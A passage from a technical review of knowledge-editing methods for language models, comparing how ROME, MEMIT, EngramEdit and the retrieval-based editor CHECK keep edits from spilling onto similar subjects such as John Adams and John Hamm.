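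An average can also hide large overlaps, such as the one between the two iPhones, and positive and negative similarities cancel out. Park and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3 also suggest that neighbours' keys overlap with the edited ones, since the edits reached neighbours mainly through shared directions.

Liu and colleagues themselves describe C as highly skewed, meaning that keys from ordinary text use some directions far more than others. The more skewed C is, the more protection the editor loses by replacing it with the identity matrix. If the edited key is again (1, 1) but C is diag(100, 1), the average squared share that ordinary text receives is 100 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 25.25 with the identity matrix and about 0.99 with C. Much of ordinary text consists of commas and common words, so a locality test made of factual questions could miss most of this difference.

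None of this shows that C protects similar subjects. The iPhone 11 error occurred with and without C, and Park and colleagues measured the value of 0.68 with MEMIT, which uses C. The best evidence for C therefore comes from ordinary text and large batches. Statistics from subject names look more promising for protecting neighbours than either C or the identity matrix. SUIT uses them for the key, and RETS does something similar with its subject constraint.

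To settle the dispute, researchers would need to hold the keys and values fixed and change only the matrix, comparing C, the identity matrix, AlphaEdit's projection and a matrix built from subject names. They should also match the editors on edit success, because replacing C with the identity matrix changes both the strength and the direction of the protection. Liu and colleagues ran RoSE with C restored, but they discuss the effect on edit success and rewordings, not on locality.

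The test questions should include CounterFact neighbours and pairs with similar names, grouped by how much their keys overlap. The batches should range from one edit to 10,000. If Liu and colleagues are right, the identity matrix should do as well as C for subjects with little overlap, whatever the batch size. If it does worse than C as batches grow, C has a benefit that S2RKE is too small to detect.

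## Editors that look up an edit by its words

An edit made with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit can affect any subject whose key overlaps with the edited subject's key. Yan and colleagues call this fuzzy retrieval, in contrast to a database, where each key is unique. Some models released in 2026 also have a memory that works more like a dictionary, with a learned vector for each short sequence of tokens. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that changes only what this memory returns, not the feed-forward weights.

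### A memory of short token sequences

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such memory, Engram, developed at DeepSeek. At each token, the model takes the two-token sequence ending there, the three-token sequence, and so on. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each sequence into a row number in a large table, and the model retrieves the vector in that row. The row number depends only on the tokens, not on what they mean. A gate then multiplies the vector by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the vector fits the context.

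*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters in this kind of memory, for sequences of two, three and four tokens. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar memory for sequences of two and three tokens, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026). Cai and colleagues ran all their tests on a third model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues built and described in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026). It has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in the memory. LongCat-Flash-Lite has no gate and averages the retrieved vectors with the token's ordinary embedding before the first layer. GPT-J and Llama 3 have no such memory, so EngramEdit can't edit them.

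### How EngramEdit writes a fact

In the edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". If each word is one token, it activates three sequences at the last subject token:

- "Danielle Darrieux"
- "of Danielle Darrieux"
- "tongue of Danielle Darrieux"

A rewording that starts with her name contains only the first of these sequences. EngramEdit therefore has the model generate four rewordings before the edit and collects the sequences from the original and all four rewordings.

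Next, much as in ROME, it searches for one vector δ that makes the model answer "English" when added to the memory's output at that token. It then divides δ among the sequences. If uⱼ is the update for sequence j, the editor minimises

Σₚ ‖(sum of the updates active in wording p) − δ‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The penalty λⱼ is larger for short sequences and for sequences common in Wikipedia, because other prompts are more likely to contain them. EngramEdit computes the updates for a whole batch of facts at once. It stores them separately, indexed by the exact sequence, because two unrelated sequences can have the same row number in the hashed tables.

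In the published settings, the penalties for sequences that don't occur in the Wikipedia sample are 0.41 for two tokens, 0.11 for three and 0.06 for four. With a single wording, the three updates come to about 8%, 31% and 57% of δ. If five wordings share only the two-token sequence, its update rises to 31%, because it helps with all five.

For a prompt about another subject, the editor applies the sum of the updates for the sequences in that prompt. If none of those sequences has an update, the model computes exactly what it did before the edit, however similar the two subjects' internal vectors are.

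### Which names can still interfere

"Eiffel Tower" and "Sears Tower" share a last token but are different two-token sequences, so an edit to one wouldn't affect a prompt about the other. An edit to the iPhone 16 also shouldn't affect the iPhone 11, even though their keys had a similarity of around 0.5 in Qwen2.5, because in a model that splits numbers into digits, one name ends in "1 6" and the other in "1 1". However, the update for "1 6" would also apply to the year 2016, which ends in the same two tokens.

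George H. W. Bush and his son George W. Bush are a harder case. If the tokenizer separates initials from full stops, the last four tokens are ". W. Bush" for the father and "George W. Bush" for the son. Both names then end in the same two-token and three-token sequences, and under the penalties above, an edit to the father would apply about 40% of δ to the son. The real share would depend on how often these sequences occur in Wikipedia, and nobody appears to have tested this pair.

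Cai and colleagues tested how the length of the edited sequences affects the results. The table gives their percentage scores on CounterFact after 2,000 edits. The unedited model's neighbourhood score was 86.8%.

| Length of edited sequences | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 98.3 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
| Three tokens | 90.3 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| Four tokens | 68.9 | 57.8 | 87.4 |
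| Two to four tokens (default) | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| One to four tokens | 99.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |

Including single tokens lowers the neighbourhood score by more than ten points. An edit to the Eiffel Tower could then change the vector for "Tower" wherever the word occurs, so the drop is good evidence that an edit can affect other subjects that share its last token. The penalty on frequently used sequences matters much less. Without it, the score was 84.7, within the margin of error of the default. Most of the protection for other subjects seems to come from requiring an exact match of at least two tokens.

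### Edits that collide with each other

When two edited facts use the same sequence but need different changes, the same update has to work for both. Cai and colleagues counted such collisions in 5,000 CounterFact edits. Of the 22,778 updated sequences, 285 (1.25%) belonged to more than one edited fact, and 433 facts (8.66%) had at least one shared sequence.

Edits failed for 48 of those 433 facts, or about 11%, and for one of the other 4,567.

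These numbers measure how much edits interfere with one another, not how they change answers about unedited subjects. The neighbourhood score was similar for facts with and without shared sequences. This is to be expected, because a collision between two edits has little bearing on whether a neighbour's prompt contains either edit's sequences.

### What happens to unedited neighbours

Cai and colleagues analysed how a run of 2,000 edits affected unedited neighbours. Before editing, the model scored the true object higher than the false one on 17,534 neighbour prompts. After editing, it scored the false object higher on 567 of these (3.23%).

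In 452 of the 567 cases, the prompt contained sequences updated for other edits but none for the edit it was meant to test. In 44 cases it contained no updated sequence, and Cai and colleagues suggest that rounding differences between runs may have reversed a close result.

The published rates imply that about nine in ten of the 17,534 prompts contained no updated sequence. In roughly three in ten of the rest, the answer changed to the false object. EngramEdit therefore protects neighbours mainly because prompts about them rarely contain an updated sequence.

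The next table compares editors on LongCat-Flash-Lite after 2,000 CounterFact edits. MoEEdit is a locate-then-edit method for mixture-of-experts models. "Memory fine-tuning" uses ordinary gradient descent to train updates for the sequences at the last subject token.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
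| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Memory fine-tuning | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Memory fine-tuning protects neighbours as well as EngramEdit does, so the protection comes from the memory rather than from EngramEdit's formula. The formula and the generated rewordings mainly help the edit apply to new wordings.

The results on zsRE are less favourable. After 2,000 edits, EngramEdit had changed 5.3% of predictions on unrelated questions from right to wrong, compared with 2.3% for MoEEdit. It kept only about 87% of the predictions that were right before editing. The analysis of updated sequences covers only CounterFact, so the cause of these losses is unclear.

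An exact match also can't stop attention from carrying an edit into the next answer when the prompt mentions the edited subject first, as happens with ROME. Cai and colleagues didn't report testing such prompts.

It is also uncertain whether a gate would help in the DeepSeek and Qwen models. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) wrote facts into the memories of small Engram models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. Each new vector opened its own gate, raising it from 0.02 to 0.99 at the fact's trigger words. The gate may also open for a neighbour's prompt that contains the same words.

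### John Adams and John Hamm: fetching the wrong edit

Other editors keep their edits in a store outside the model and search it for each question. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (Simon and Ewetz, 2025) introduces one called CHECK, designed for questions that need several facts. CHECK splits a question into steps, each with a subject and a relation. For each step, a separate embedding model turns the subject and relation into a vector, which CHECK compares with the vectors of the stored edits. If the closest edit has a cosine similarity above 0.8, CHECK takes the answer from that edit. Otherwise, it asks the language model.

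Simon and Ewetz use John Adams and John Hamm as an example of names that are hard to tell apart in this way. Suppose a stored edit changes John Adams's birthplace to Toronto, and someone asks where John Hamm was born. CHECK first tries to identify the person, and if the store has edits about him, it searches only those. If there are none, it searches every edit, in case it has misidentified him. Nobody has edited a fact about Hamm, so CHECK searches every edit even if it identifies him correctly. If his vector is close enough to the one for Adams, CHECK answers "Toronto".

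#### Encoding the subject and relation together

To reduce such errors, CHECK encodes the subject and relation as one string, such as "John Adams, place of birth". It leaves out the new object, which a question wouldn't contain. It also uses cosine similarity, whereas earlier editors used the dot product, which depends on the lengths of the vectors. Suppose the vector for Adams is (1, 0) and the one for Hamm is (1.5, 0.5). The dot product of Adams's vector with itself is 1, but with Hamm's it is 1.5, so Hamm looks like the better match. The cosine similarities are 1 and 0.95, so Adams is correctly ranked first.

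Simon and Ewetz tested this on 500 strings, made by pairing 50 people named some version of John with ten relations. With the dot product, scores for different strings overlapped heavily with scores for identical ones. With cosine similarity and the combined strings, they did not overlap.

This result is weak evidence because some separation was almost guaranteed. A string always has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, and a different string almost always has less. In practice, a question may phrase the relation differently from the stored edit, so even the correct match would score below 1. The test also didn't include names without relations, so it doesn't measure how much adding the relation helps.

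#### The error that remains

Some pairs of different strings still had similarities of around 0.9, above CHECK's threshold of 0.8, so CHECK could fetch an edit about a different John. A higher threshold would exclude more of these pairs, but in a test on 100 cases, accuracy peaked at thresholds between 0.75 and 0.85 and fell steeply at thresholds of 0.90 and above, presumably because CHECK then missed relevant edits. Simon and Ewetz don't report how often CHECK fetches an edit about the wrong subject.

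*Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026) counts wrong retrievals in a system that applies experts' corrections across a medical knowledge base. A correction for the drug tretinoin also retrieved 43 entries for isotretinoin, a different drug whose name contains the first. Six corrections caused all 139 false retrievals, and in 115 cases the system then rewrote a description that was already correct.

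Retrieval can also get harder as a store grows. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) reports that similarity search over 16,309 stored facts was 45.7% accurate when each fact was a short subject–relation–object string and 4.1% accurate when it was a full sentence. This supports CHECK's choice of short strings, but more than half of the searches failed even with them.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) uses exact lookup instead of similarity search. A language model extracts the subject and relation from the question, and the store looks up a hash of that exact pair. It returns the matching fact or reports that there is none. John Adams and John Hamm therefore have different keys, however close their vectors are. The remaining risk is that the model extracts the wrong subject or relation. If it extracts "John Adams" from a question about John Quincy Adams, the store will return the father's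 fact.

### A wrong lookup and a partial change in weights

With ROME, Hamm would receive only a share of the change to Adams's value, which might not be enough to change the answer about him. With CHECK, an edit with a similarity of 0.79 has no effect on the answer, while one with a similarity of 0.81 replaces it completely, however well the model knows the neighbour.

EngramEdit falls between the two. It applies an update only when there is an exact match, but a neighbouring subject may receive only part of the change, and it may keep its original answer if that answer had a large lead over the alternatives.

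A wrong lookup is easier to undo, because the model's own knowledge of Hamm is intact. A developer can see which edit CHECK fetched and correct or delete it. ROME, by contrast, adds the changes from a long series of edits together in the same matrix.

EngramEdit's updates can also be switched off individually. With all updates on, the model gave the new answer to 5,850 test prompts about edited facts. When Cai and colleagues disabled the updates for each tested fact, which covered an average of 4.7 sequences, the model stopped giving the new answer to 5,228 of those prompts. When they disabled the same number of other updates instead, it still gave the new answer to all of them. A developer could use the same procedure to find which update had changed an answer about a neighbour.
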